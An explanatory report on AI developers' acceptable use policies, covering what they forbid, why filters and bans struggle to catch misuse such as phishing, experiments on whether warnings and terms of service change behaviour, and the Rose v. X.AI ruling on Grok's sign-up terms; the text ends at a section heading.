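# Acceptable use policies for AI models: how far they prevent misuse and how far they can be enforced

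## What acceptable use policies are and how they are meant to work

An acceptable use policy for an AI model, which some developers call a usage policy, is the developer's written list of forbidden uses. It typically forbids fraud, malware, help with weapons, and sexual images of real people made without their consent. Employers, schools, libraries and web hosts set similar rules for computers and networks long before AI developers did. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) finds one of the closest parallels in public libraries' rules for 3D printers. Like AI models, these printers can make many different things, and some libraries forbid using them to print untraceable guns.

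By itself the list is only a notice. It becomes part of a contract when the developer writes it into its terms of service, meaning the whole standard agreement between a provider and its users, or into the licence that comes with a model people can download. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover the chatbot Claude, include the acceptable use policy, and a person agrees to them simply by using the service. Lawyers call this kind of agreement an adhesion contract: one side drafts it and the other can take it or leave it. Nobody who signs up for a chatbot haggles over the clause on phishing. (Whether signing up really creates a binding contract is a question for the courts, and the issue in *Rose v. X.AI*.)

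Large customers can negotiate different terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) allow case-by-case exceptions for particular partners, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lets the company agree on different restrictions with some government customers. In a blog post also called *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman pointed out that outsiders who read the published policy may therefore believe that arms makers, for example, cannot use a model, when a private contract may allow it.

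Technical controls block, detect or limit a use in practice. They include filters, account monitoring, identity checks and training a model to refuse certain requests. Unlike a written rule, a technical control does not depend on the user choosing to comply. But developers also use the written policy as a specification for these controls, so it can shape what a model does even if hardly any users read it. Klyman gives two examples. OpenAI reported that it had removed some material that broke its usage policies, such as certain erotic content, from GPT-4's training data, and had trained the model to refuse some forbidden requests. When Anthropic tested Claude 3 for needless refusals, it defined an unsafe prompt as one that violated its acceptable use policy.

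Open-weight models are different because anyone can download the parameters, the numbers that training produces, and run the model on their own hardware. The developer then cannot watch requests or close an account, and users can retrain the model until it stops refusing. This leaves the licence as the developer's only way to restrict use.

### What developers forbid

The fullest survey of these policies is now more than two years old. Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024, 12 of which released the weights of their main models. He made each distinct forbidden use a category, 127 in all, and counted a developer in a category only if its wording was nearly identical. Twenty-six policies named misinformation or disinformation, 26 named harassment or abuse, 21 named harm to children or child sexual abuse material, and only seven named weapons.

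The survey measures how much each developer spelled out. Nine developers did not mention child abuse material, but that doesn't mean they allowed it, since most policies also ban anything illegal. Anthropic listed the most categories, with 69, while OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere listed 46 each and the start-up Writer listed 14. Some categories have little to do with public harm, such as the common ban on using a model's outputs to train another model, which protects the developer from competitors. The survey also omits xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok.

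OpenAI and Anthropic both put new versions into force in November 2026. On three much-discussed misuses they now read as follows.

| Use | OpenAI, from 20 November 2026 | Anthropic, from 12 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | Forbids compromising another's system, "including malicious or abusive cyber activity" | Eight separate bans, covering malware, ransomware, botnets and more; expressly allows authorised security testing |
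| Sexual deepfakes | Forbids non-consensual intimate content, and any use of a person's likeness without consent that could confuse authenticity | Forbids non-consensual intimate imagery, threats to share it and tools for making it; separately forbids all sexually explicit content |
| Election persuasion | Forbids political campaigning and lobbying, as well as election interference | Forbids deception, voter suppression and disruption of elections; has no general ban on campaigning |

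Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies on malware differ mostly in how detailed they are. Anthropic's states an exemption for security testers who have a client's permission, while testers have to infer one from the words "malicious or abusive" in OpenAI's.

The difference on sexual deepfakes matters more for enforcement. If a policy bans intimate pictures of real adults only when the person did not consent, a reviewer has to guess, because consent isn't visible in a picture. Anthropic's blanket ban on explicit content means reviewers don't have to guess about anything explicit, but it also forbids a good deal that harms nobody.

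OpenAI and Anthropic now disagree about what makes election-related use harmful. A volunteer who has a chatbot draft an honest, signed leaflet for a council candidate breaks OpenAI's rules but does not break Anthropic's as written. In 2024, Klyman listed both companies among the developers that banned political campaigning, and Google among those that did not. The terms of the Chinese developers Baidu and DeepSeek at that time forbade content "subverting state power" or "overthrowing the socialist system", in wording that closely followed Chinese regulatory guidance. DeepSeek also broadly banned some types of sexual content. A person may therefore be allowed to do on one developer's service what another developer forbids.

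### Anthropic's revision of November 2026

Anthropic has loosened its restrictions on political uses since 2023. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) barred businesses from using its products for "political advocacy or lobbying" and for targeted election campaigns. By September 2025, the policy had a narrower rule against "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". In *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, Rijo (2026) compares the old and new texts and finds that this rule has also been removed. The remaining rules ban particular methods, such as mass automated calls that hide their artificial origin, fabricated endorsements, false information about voting procedures and intimidation that keeps people from the polls.

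The largest addition is a section on deceptive campaigns, which covers fake accounts, fake reviews, hidden sponsors and networks of websites that pose as independent of each other. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the company had caught state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run such networks. The company concedes that its policy already prohibited this in rules scattered over several sections, so much of the new section reorganizes existing rules. Rijo singles out as new a ban on spreading misleading content online to steer the answers of search engines and AI systems.

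The revision also removes automatically generated news and other published content from the list of high-risk uses, for which Anthropic had required human review and a disclosure that AI was involved. The remaining entries are now more specific and cover eleven areas, including medicine, credit and hiring. New requirements apply to hardware that acts on Claude's output without human approval, such as a vehicle or an industrial press. A qualified person must be able to stop the machine at any time, and the machine must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection.

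A new rule also prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) reports that Anthropic will enforce it mainly through Claude's existing ability to end an abusive conversation. This is one of the easier rules in the document to enforce because the whole offence takes place inside the conversation, where Anthropic's systems can detect it and respond.

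The change with the widest reach lowered the level of proof Anthropic requires before it acts against a user. In 2023 it reserved the right to act if it were to "discover" a violation, and the September 2025 version used "learn" instead. The current wording is "If we suspect that you may have violated our Usage Policy", and the possible responses now range from a warning through slower or limited access to termination. The lower threshold makes sense for a company that seldom finds out what its users did after a session ended, but it also leaves more room for penalising people who did nothing wrong. Anthropic adds in the same passage that running into an automatic block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

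### Six conditions for a rule to prevent a misuse

Some people will follow a clear rule whether or not anyone enforces it. Klyman makes this point in the policies' favour: most companies and individuals are not bad actors, and may stay within the rules despite gaps in enforcement. For them it is enough that the rule exists and that they know of it. A user who intends to break the rule is a harder case, and there six things have to hold:

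1. The rule covers the act.
2. The rule binds the user.
3. The developer can see the use.
4. The developer can tell that the use is one it forbids.
5. The developer can impose a consequence.
6. The consequence stops this user, or the prospect of it deters others.

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) borrows an example from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that involves all six: a phishing email that looks exactly like a harmless one. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a short, friendly message telling staff that payroll is moving to a new system and that everyone needs to log in through the link below and confirm their bank details by Friday. Human resources departments often send messages like this, but this user doesn't work in one, and the link will lead to a copy of the company's login page that records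 passwords.

Both Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies clearly prohibit this email, so deciding whether it is covered is the easy part. Anthropic forbids phishing by name, along with websites that mimic legitimate ones. OpenAI forbids "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation".

A user who opens an account in the ordinary way accepts the terms, so if he breaks a rule, the developer can at least argue that he broke a contract. That argument is harder to make if he is using somebody else's account, or a product that another company has built on the model. Anthropic extends its policy to the "end users" of such products, though they may never have seen a page with Anthropic's name on it. Without a contract, a developer can't sue for breach, but it can still refuse a request.

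Next, the developer has to see what the user is doing. If the chatbot runs on the developer's own servers, the request and the reply both pass through them, but if the user has downloaded an open-weight model to a laptop, the developer sees neither and enforcement stops there. Even on its own servers, the developer sees only the drafting. The sending, the fake login page and the stolen passwords may all be on systems it cannot see.

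In this example, it is hard to tell that the use is forbidden because the fraudulent email and an honest one have the same text. Developers screen requests with classifiers, automated systems that label a request, an output or an account as likely to break a rule. A classifier that has only the text must give both emails the same label, so it either obstructs every human resources department with a new payroll system or lets the fraud through.

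Suppose instead that phishing requests do differ slightly from honest ones on average. Out of a million requests for emails of this type, one in a thousand is fraudulent, and a classifier catches 90 per cent of the fraudulent requests while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the honest ones. These figures are invented, and optimistic about the classifier's accuracy. The classifier would flag 900 fraudulent requests and 9,990 honest ones. Only about one flagged request in twelve would be fraudulent, so a developer that banned everyone flagged would mostly ban honest customers.

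To do better, the developer needs information from outside the email. The same account may have asked for forty versions of the message in the names of forty companies, or for help copying a login page. It may share a payment card with an account that the developer has already closed. But Klyman warned that enforcement may require close monitoring of users, which could put their privacy at risk, or lead to more refusals of innocent requests. The developer can also have users prove who they are in advance. Anthropic does this for security work, where an attacker and a hired tester may want identical code. Testers can apply to its Cyber Verification Program for access with adjusted safeguards. A similar scheme is unlikely for people who write office emails.

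The problem also affects the statistics that developers publish. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and reports that about 0.002 per cent of requests violated the company's election rules, which would be around five conversations. The figure is good evidence that people rarely ask Claude openly for election fraud. It is very unlikely to include requests for what looked like ordinary campaign material but was meant for a network of fake accounts.

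A developer that suspects misuse of a hosted service can easily block the reply, or slow or ban the account. Bans are the usual penalty, and OpenAI and Anthropic both report on them. Legal action is much rarer. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, they knew of no developer that had sought damages or a court order to enforce its terms, although Microsoft and xAI have gone to court over misuse of their models.

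Last, the penalty has to reduce misuse. A ban comes too late to stop a phishing email that has already been sent. The banned user can also open a second account. Anthropic forbids this, but someone who ignored the rule against phishing is unlikely to obey the rule against coming back. They can also switch to another developer's chatbot or an open-weight model, or write the email themselves. A ban is more disruptive for someone who has built an operation around one service, with automated scripts and dozens of paid accounts. Deterrence depends on how likely users think they are to get caught and how much they would miss the account.

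For this email, the rule is clear, the user is probably bound by a contract, and the developer can impose a penalty. The misuse most likely goes ahead anyway, because the developer cannot recognise the email as misuse. With other misuses, enforcement fails at other points. If a user asked for ransomware and began by naming the target hospital, the developer could easily recognise the misuse on a hosted service, but would not see the request if the user were running a downloaded model.

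### Safeguard or mirage

Developers present their policies as one way they keep their models safe. Anthropic says its policy is meant to prevent the use of its products "to create or contribute to real-world harm". OpenAI claims less, calling its policies "just one way we set clear expectations". In 2024 a US government agency asked whether open models could reduce equity in fields such as healthcare, criminal justice and housing. Meta replied in part that the acceptable use policy for its downloadable model Llama 2 prohibits certain high-risk uses.

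Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubt that such answers have much legal basis. A licence normally works because the licensor owns something, usually a copyright, that others may not use without permission. But Henderson and Lemley argue that copyright probably does not protect most of what a model produces, and may not protect the model's weights either, so it is unclear what there is to license. The developer could rely on ordinary contract law instead, but copyright preemption may block its claims. Under this US rule, state-law claims, including some contract claims, fail where they recreate rights that federal copyright law governs. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against unauthorised access to computers, offers only limited help. Henderson and Lemley do not regard this as a misfortune, since enforceable terms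 would also let companies scare off safety researchers and shut out competitors. They would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI are harmful and forbid those by statute, though they accept that this leaves developers with even fewer tools against misuse.

Henderson and Lemley's argument is about enforcement in court, and a company doesn't need a court to close an account. Even if they are right on every point of law, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can still use filters and ban users, though it would still have trouble recognising phishing emails. Their argument matters much more for open-weight models, because once the weights are on someone else's machine, the developer has few ways to enforce its rules other than the law.

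Governments have begun to legislate on acceptable use policies. California's AI Transparency Act requires certain responsible-use terms to accompany models. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their policies to regulators and to the firms that build on the models but, as Klyman notes, does not require developers to enforce them. China's 2023 rules go further by requiring providers to warn, restrict or cut off anyone who uses their services to break the law.

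## Experiments on whether people read and obey written rules

Even users who are willing to follow a rule have to know about it. Studies dating back to well before chatbots became popular have found that almost nobody reads standard terms. Fewer experiments have tested whether showing people a rule just as they are about to break it changes what they do. Sometimes it does, but the effect depends heavily on who sees the rule.

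Users who might break a rule can be careless, tempted or determined. A careless user breaks a rule because he doesn't know it or hasn't thought about it. A tempted user suspects the act is forbidden and wants to do it anyway, but hasn't decided whether to. A determined user has decided to do it and treats the rule as an obstacle. The same person may be careless about one rule and determined to break another.

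### How many people read the terms

The best-known figure comes from *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, in which Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 companies that sold software online. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most who opened it read only a small part.

In an earlier draft with a slightly smaller sample, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) used browsing records from January 2007. A research company had recruited American households that agreed to install software recording every page they visited and how long they stayed there. The researchers counted anyone who kept a licence page open for more than one second as a reader, which is generous. They tried three definitions of a shopper: someone who viewed at least two pages of a company's site, someone who viewed at least five,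 and someone who began to pay. The share of shoppers who counted as readers stayed between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent under all three definitions.

The study tested a theory from law and economics, which holds that a minority of careful readers protects everyone else because sellers who offer bad terms will lose their business. One theoretical example needed about a third of buyers to be informed, so 0.2 per cent is far too few. The theory is even less reassuring for an acceptable use policy, because a careful reader might shame a company into dropping an unfair clause but does not make other users obey the rule against fake reviews.

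The draft left out companies that made buyers click "I agree" at the checkout, so its figure describes people who had to look for the licence. Marotta-Wurgler's *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* used the same kind of browsing records and found that displaying a licence more prominently had little effect on how many people read it. Those who did read it were just as likely to buy when the terms were one-sided. Other researchers report higher figures. The Behavioural Insights Team, which ran six experiments on online terms for the British government, cites estimates that between under 1 per cent and roughly 20 per cent of people open terms or privacy policies.

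People barely read terms of service even when they cannot skip the page. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Of these, 74 per cent accepted the privacy policy through a quick-join button without opening it. Everyone then had to pass through the terms of service, which would take about 16 minutes to read. Participants spent an average of 51 seconds on that page, with a median of 14 seconds. One clause let NameDrop share users' data with the US National Security Agency and with employers, and another took users' first-born child as payment. Ninety-eight per cent of participants missed these clauses, and 93 per cent agreed to the terms.

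Older people did only slightly better. In *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) repeated the exercise with 500 Americans aged 50 or over, using terms that required users to give up a kidney or other "redundant organ". Of the participants, 77.6 per cent skipped the privacy policy and 83.4 per cent then accepted the terms. Yet 65 per cent of people over 50 in a survey published in 2019 said that they read such policies, so surveys that ask people whether they read the terms are a poor guide to whether they do.

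The NameDrop experiments may somewhat exaggerate how often people ignore terms of service. Participants in the later one thought they were evaluating a website before its launch and knew they could delete the account afterwards, so they had little at stake. Someone who noticed the organ clause may also have accepted it because they reasonably assumed nobody would enforce it.

Length is part of the reason people don't read policies, and a short policy shown on the screen does get some attention. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe an experiment by Steinfeld in which almost 80 per cent of the 64 people who got only a link to a policy accepted it without opening it. People who saw the policy itself on the screen, which was 451 words long, spent close to a minute on it.

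But a simpler text may not leave people any better informed. For *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) had a market research firm run a survey about risky sexual behaviour, a subject on which most people care who sees their answers. They randomly varied the format of the privacy notice, using simplification techniques that lawmakers and campaigners recommend. These made little or no difference to how well respondents understood the notice, how much they were willing to reveal or what rights they thought they had. Ben-Shahar had already co-written a book on the failure of mandatory disclosure, and he and Chilton worried that readers would distrust a result that matched their expectations. They therefore circulated a draft of the paper before collecting any data, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*.

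For AI tools, the evidence is more indirect. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, examined 86 generative AI tools and found that all of them had online terms. They write that very few users read these terms, but their source is the study by Bakos and colleagues, which tracked software shoppers in 2007. Newman and Sawicki analysed what the documents contain, mainly on copyright and legal disputes, and did not test what users know. People signing up for a chatbot probably do not read much more than people buying software did. But they may have learned some of the rules from the news or from a chatbot's refusals, which counting page visits would not detect.

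### What an unread rule can still do

Most rules in an acceptable use policy are easy to guess, unlike the absurd clauses in NameDrop's terms, which nobody could have guessed. A person doesn't need to open Anthropic's policy to know that it forbids stealing passwords. It hardly matters that so few people read rules like this.

Whether people read the policy matters for rules that a reasonable person would not expect. A volunteer who asks OpenAI's chatbot for an honest leaflet about a council candidate breaks a rule that Anthropic's current policy does not contain. He breaks it through carelessness, and will probably keep doing so unless the rule appears on his screen. A hobbyist who has never thought about the developer's competitors could likewise break the common ban on using a model's outputs to train another model.

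*Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) reports four studies of contracts that a company had obtained by fraud. Clauses that people had not read when they signed still had a significant psychological effect on them when they discovered the clauses later. A user who gets an email quoting a rule he never read may therefore take it seriously, whether or not a court would find that he had agreed to it, but the email would come only after he had broken the rule once.

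A developer that hosts its own model can act earlier than that, by showing the relevant rule after it receives a request and before it replies. The experiments on this timing took place on discussion forums, pornography sites and hacked computers.

### Careless users: rules at the top of a discussion

In 2016, Reddit's science forum had 13.5 million subscribers and about 1,200 volunteer moderators, who were removing roughly half of all comments by newcomers. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2019) describes an experiment in which Matias and the moderators posted the rules at the top of some discussions but not others. The experiment ran for 29 days and covered 2,190 discussions with 18,264 comments by newcomers. The moderators hid from themselves which discussions carried the rules, so that this could not influence which comments they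 removed.

The notice raised the chance that a newcomer's comment would comply with the rules by about 8 percentage points. The chance without it was 52.5 per cent, according to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, so the notice brought it to about 61 per cent. That is a decent effect for a few lines of text, but almost two in five newcomers' comments still broke the rules.

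The notice also increased the number of newcomers' comments by 70 per cent on average. Suppose a discussion without the notice attracts 100 such comments, of which moderators would remove about 47. If both average effects held in that discussion, there would be 170 comments with the notice, and moderators would remove about 66. They would have more to delete even though a larger share of people were behaving well. Matias accepts that total removals may have risen. He also could not tell whether the notice changed how individuals behaved or attracted different people.

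Many of these newcomers were probably careless users. Reddit's algorithms send people from one forum to another, and someone who arrives from a forum full of jokes may not realise that this one deletes them. Newcomers also learned the penalty from the notice, which began "Comments will be removed if they are jokes, memes, abusive, off-topic". It mentioned the 1,200 moderators too, which gave newcomers good reason to believe that someone would apply the penalty.

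Gentler messages have done worse. *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro, 2024) tested seven of them on 4,081 people using an imitation social media feed. The messages, shown when participants entered the platform, included appeals to empathy, reminders of their reputation, and statements about what other people do or approve of. None significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful content such as hate speech. These were general appeals to people who had not yet done anything, whereas the Reddit notice listed specific acts that would get a comment deleted. A request to "use AI responsibly" on a chatbot's login page would be more like the messages that failed.

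### Tempted users: warnings before a forbidden click

Users who are tempted to break a rule are harder to study, because few people will volunteer for an experiment on whether they look for illegal pornography. Australian researchers avoided this problem by building a fitness website for young men and placing fake advertisements on it. Visitors did not know they were in an experiment.

The group published the first trial as *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users* (2022). The advertisement offered "barely legal" pornography, a lawful stand-in for child abuse material. The researchers randomly sent the 419 people who clicked on it either straight to the site's landing page or to one of four warnings. One warning was that the police could trace the person's computer address, another was that the material might be illegal, and the other two described harm to viewers or to victims. Of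 those who saw no warning, 73 per cent tried to enter the site, compared with 50 per cent of those who saw the police or illegality warnings. Across all four warnings, between 38 and 52 per cent of people turned back, compared with 27 per cent of those who saw no warning.

The second trial is closer to the rules on sexual deepfakes because it was about sharing sexual pictures of other people. Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022), in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, advertised a fake site that promised free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman, and 528 people clicked. Of those shown no warning, 60 per cent tried to enter. Of those shown a full-screen message that it is a crime to share sexual images of people who look under 18, 43 per cent did. Adding a short animation of a man being arrested cut this to 38 per cent.

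These are large effects for a single message. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department programme that grades crime prevention measures, rates the warnings "Effective". But some of the effect may come from the interruption itself. People in the comparison groups went straight to the landing page, while everyone else saw an extra screen first, and no group saw a neutral screen. The researchers also measured only whether people tried to enter that one site, so some of those who turned back may have looked for the same thing elsewhere.

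A much larger project tested warnings on a real service, the British version of Pornhub. From early 2021, the site showed a warning whenever a search included terms that its owner associated with child abuse material. From March 2022, a chatbot appeared with the warning and directed people to an anonymous helpline. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) reports about 4.4 million warnings before the data ended in 2023. In one year of detailed records, almost 82 per cent of the browsing sessions that triggered a warning had only one.

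That 82 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks. The site blocked the search as well as warning about it. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, the charity that developed the chatbot, users see a message that no results exist. Someone whose search returns nothing has a practical reason to try a different one, even if the warning didn't trouble them. The list of terms was also broad enough to catch some people who were not looking for abuse material. The records track sessions rather than people, so someone who came back in a private browsing window would appear to be a new user.

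The share of searches that triggered the warning fell from about 0.101 per cent in July 2021, when the site showed only the warning, to 0.080 per cent in July 2022, when the chatbot was running too. In July 2023, when the chatbot was off for most of the month, the share was 0.088 per cent. Scanlan and colleagues conclude that the project contributed to the decline, but they had no figures from before the first warning appeared, so the effect of the warning itself is unknown. Few people took up the offer of help. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and received 1,656 requests for more information.

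### Determined users: banners on hacked computers

Well under 1 per cent of the Pornhub sessions that received a warning continued to trigger it after seven warnings. The sessions with the most warnings also had a larger share of searches for the flagged terms. Scanlan and colleagues found no sign that the messages affected this group.

Experiments on computer intruders also test whether a notice affects people who have already decided to break a rule. *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments with computers set up solely to attract attacks. Some displayed a warning banner once an intruder had got in, and others displayed nothing. The first experiment recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers, and the second recorded 3,768 on 502 computers.

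The banner shortened intrusions but did not reduce their number or make intruders leave at once. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, in which offenders continue but limit how much they offend, or for how long, to lower their risk of getting caught. The banner had less effect on the length of repeat visits to computers with a fast connection.

Shorter visits may not be safer, since an intruder who leaves early may just have worked faster. In a later experiment by Maimon and others, summarised by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, a banner had no statistically significant effect on whether intruders explored the system or changed file permissions. The evidence that a banner limits what intruders do is therefore weaker than the evidence that it shortens their visits.

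The phisher with the payroll email is like these intruders. He knows that fraud is forbidden, so a notice that repeats the rule gives him no new reason to stop. It could even help him a little by revealing that his wording triggered the developer's filter. He can then change the wording or continue from another account.

### Warnings inside an AI service

None of these experiments showed a rule to someone who was asking an AI model for something forbidden. The Pornhub chatbot gave only prewritten replies and was designed to direct people to the helpline. But a chatbot developer might use a process similar to that project's, in which a person types a request, an automated check flags it, and a message appears instead of the result.

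A developer could run a better test than Pornhub's at fairly low expense. It could randomly assign flagged requests to receive a bare refusal, a refusal that names the rule, or a refusal that names the rule and warns that further violations may lead to the loss of the account. It could then compare how many users in each group rephrase the request and try again. This would separate the effect of the notice from the effect of the block, which is not possible with the Pornhub data. It would not show how many users took their request to another developer's model.

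The wording of the last group's message could matter a good deal. The notices that changed behaviour on Reddit and in the Australian trials mostly referred to a means of enforcement, such as moderators, the police or the criminal law. A chatbot developer's main means of enforcement is closing accounts, and how far that deters people depends on how its bans work in practice.

Warnings have a clear advantage over bans when most flagged requests are honest, as in the invented phishing example, because a user flagged by mistake loses a few seconds instead of his account. But honest users who see many mistaken warnings may learn to click them away, much as people already do with terms of service.

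Warnings also work only if a person reads them. *Warning computer hackers shortens their intrusion* (Roberts, 2014) quotes Maimon describing the intruders in his study as "people committing crimes, sitting in front of a computer". But many requests to AI models come from other software, including scripts that send thousands of prompts without anyone watching the replies. If a script requests forty versions of a phishing email, a warning will go into a log file that the script's owner may never open. Refusing the request or blocking the account would at least stop the script from getting the emails.

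## Rose v. X.AI: when signing up makes a binding contract

American courts can hold users to terms they never read, but only if the company made those terms easy to notice. The law professor Eric Goldman reports in *Court Upholds Instagram's TOS* that when the activist group Feds for Freedom objected that it had never read Instagram's terms, a judge replied that clear and conspicuous notice was enough. In 2026 two federal judges in California ruled that xAI had not made its terms easy enough to notice on the sign-up page for its chatbot Grok. Those terms included xAI's rules against misuse.

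### The page and the order

Devin Rose opened a free Grok account on 11 March 2025. On 12 July he paid $30 for a month of SuperGrok, the paid version. He alleges that xAI did not make clear that the subscription would renew, that he could not get through the cancellation process, and that xAI charged him $30 a month for three more months. He sued in June 2026 on behalf of himself and other US subscribers. Tech Times UK's *Grok Sued for $100 Million Over 9-Step Subscription Cancelation* (2026) reports that the case could involve $100 million in claims. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

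xAI's terms required users to settle disputes in private arbitration, so the company asked the court to send Rose there. On 22 October 2026 Judge Noël Wise refused. Rose admitted that he had created the account and bought the subscription. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026), he argued that he had never agreed to the terms because the sign-up page did not display them conspicuously.

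PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* describes the sign-up page, which another judge had already examined in August in *Skaggs v. X.AI*. The page had a black background and a large white heading, "Create your account", above four buttons for signing up with X, email, Apple or Google. The line "Already have an account? Sign in" appeared below the buttons, followed by empty space. Gray text at the very bottom read "By continuing, you agree to xAI's Terms of Service and Privacy Policy", with the links in white.

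Judge Wise applied a two-part test from California law and Ninth Circuit decisions (the Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for the western states). Terms bind a user who had no actual knowledge of them only if the site gave reasonably conspicuous notice and the user then did something that unambiguously showed agreement. Judges look at the kind of transaction and the design of the page to decide whether a notice was conspicuous.

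The kind of transaction favoured xAI. Someone who opens an account expects to use it again, and Judge Wise accepted that such a person would also expect some terms to apply.

The page's design did not draw enough attention to the terms. Rose chose "Sign up with email", the second of the four buttons, and Judge Wise wrote that he then "had no reason to continue reading". xAI argued that the page was uncluttered, so a reasonable user would see the whole column. Judge Wise agreed that an uncluttered page can draw attention to a notice, but said that in the cases xAI relied on, users also had to acknowledge the terms explicitly. Goldman (2026), in *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases*, doubts that those cases are as decisive as she suggested. Judge Wise added in a footnote that a notice at the edge of a computer screen is easier to miss than one on a phone, because the user has more screen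 to search.

She also adopted the reasoning of Judge Beth Labson Freeman in *Skaggs*, a privacy case that xAI wanted to move to Texas. Judge Freeman had pointed out that the line for existing users gives a new user another reason to stop reading. She was also not persuaded by the white links, because the surrounding text was light gray and the heading, which was not a link, was also white.

xAI had a second argument in *Skaggs*, which was that users agreed to the terms again each time they sent Grok a message. The chat screen did carry a notice to that effect. xAI described it as directly beneath the box where users type, which the judge called "patently untrue": the box was in the top third of the page and the notice at the very bottom. So months of regular use did not make up for the faulty sign-up.

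Judge Wise did not decide whether xAI's renewals were deceptive or whether its arbitration clause was fair. She also did not need to decide whether pressing "Sign up with email" was a clear enough act of agreement. Goldman sees another potentially fatal flaw there, because the notice referred to "continuing" while the button referred to signing up. xAI can appeal without waiting for the rest of the case. The Ninth Circuit (2026) decided such an appeal by the alarm company SimpliSafe in August, upholding part of the lower court's refusal and reversing the rest.

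### Clickwrap, sign-in wrap and browsewrap

California courts sort online terms by what the user has to do to accept them, and Frankfurt Kurnit's *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable* lists four types. A browsewrap links to the terms and treats use of the site as acceptance. Courts seldom enforce browsewraps against consumers who did not know about the terms. A clickwrap requires the user to tick a box or press "I agree", and a scrollwrap also requires scrolling through the text first. Courts routinely enforce both. Grok's page was a sign-in wrap, which falls between browsewraps and these two types. The user presses a button to sign up, and a notice on the page states that doing so counts as agreement.

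The leading recent case on sign-in wraps is *Chabolla v. ClassPass*, which the Ninth Circuit decided on 27 February 2025. Katherine Chabolla took out a trial subscription with ClassPass, which sells access to gyms and exercise classes, and sued over charges that resumed after the pandemic closures. She had gone through three screens to sign up, each with a notice about the terms of use. The judges held, by two votes to one, that none of the screens bound her to those terms. The notice on the first screen was not conspicuous enough. On the other two, the buttons read "Continue" and "Redeem now", and pressing them did not clearly mean agreeing to a contract. Judge Jay Bybee dissented, warning that trivial differences between websites would now produce opposite results and that companies would be pushed towards clickwraps.

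Rose signed up to Grok twelve days after the *Chabolla* decision. xAI still had not fixed the page when Austin Skaggs signed up in September 2025. Goldman writes in *Grok's TOS Formation Failed* that the design may have been marginally passable before *Chabolla* but is now clearly deficient.

Later cases support Judge Bybee's warning about small differences. In July 2026 a judge in the same California district found that the skin clinic chain LaserAway had displayed its terms conspicuously enough, but refused to order arbitration because the page did not make clear that pressing the "Get More Info" button meant agreeing to them (National Law Review, *"GET MORE INFO" IS NOT AN AGREEMENT*, 2026). Proskauer's *Why a Transaction's Context Matters* (2025) describes a case in which an online retailer put an underlined blue link to its terms directly below its "Place Order" button. The judge approved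 of the design but refused to enforce the terms because of the kind of transaction.

Companies also win some of these cases. *Twitter's TOS Formation Upheld* (Goldman, 2025) describes a Connecticut judge's decision to enforce the terms of X, the social network affiliated with xAI, whose homepage had bright blue links close to the sign-up buttons. ClassPass, after losing to one subscriber, won against another in the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Compel Arbitration and Stay the Case*.

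A company can avoid most of this uncertainty by having users tick a box to accept its terms. Rob Freund, a lawyer quoted by PPC Land, said that with a tick box there would have been "no need to get into these design minutiae". Companies hesitate to add one because each extra step may reduce sign-ups.

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, tried to summarise this area of law in its *Restatement of the Law, Consumer Contracts*, which it approved in 2022. Restatements are not binding, but judges often follow them. Under this one, standard terms become part of a contract if the consumer agrees to the transaction after reasonable notice of the terms and a reasonable opportunity to review them. The consumer doesn't have to read the terms or agree to each one. To balance this, judges are meant to scrutinise the terms and strike out unfair ones. Two of the three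 drafters, Omri Ben-Shahar and Florencia Marotta-Wurgler, had studied how little people read or learn from such terms, which helps to explain why the drafters put more weight on the content of terms than on consumers' consent. Consumer advocates and a group of state attorneys general attacked earlier drafts for making it too easy to bind people.

### What the same defect does to the usage rules

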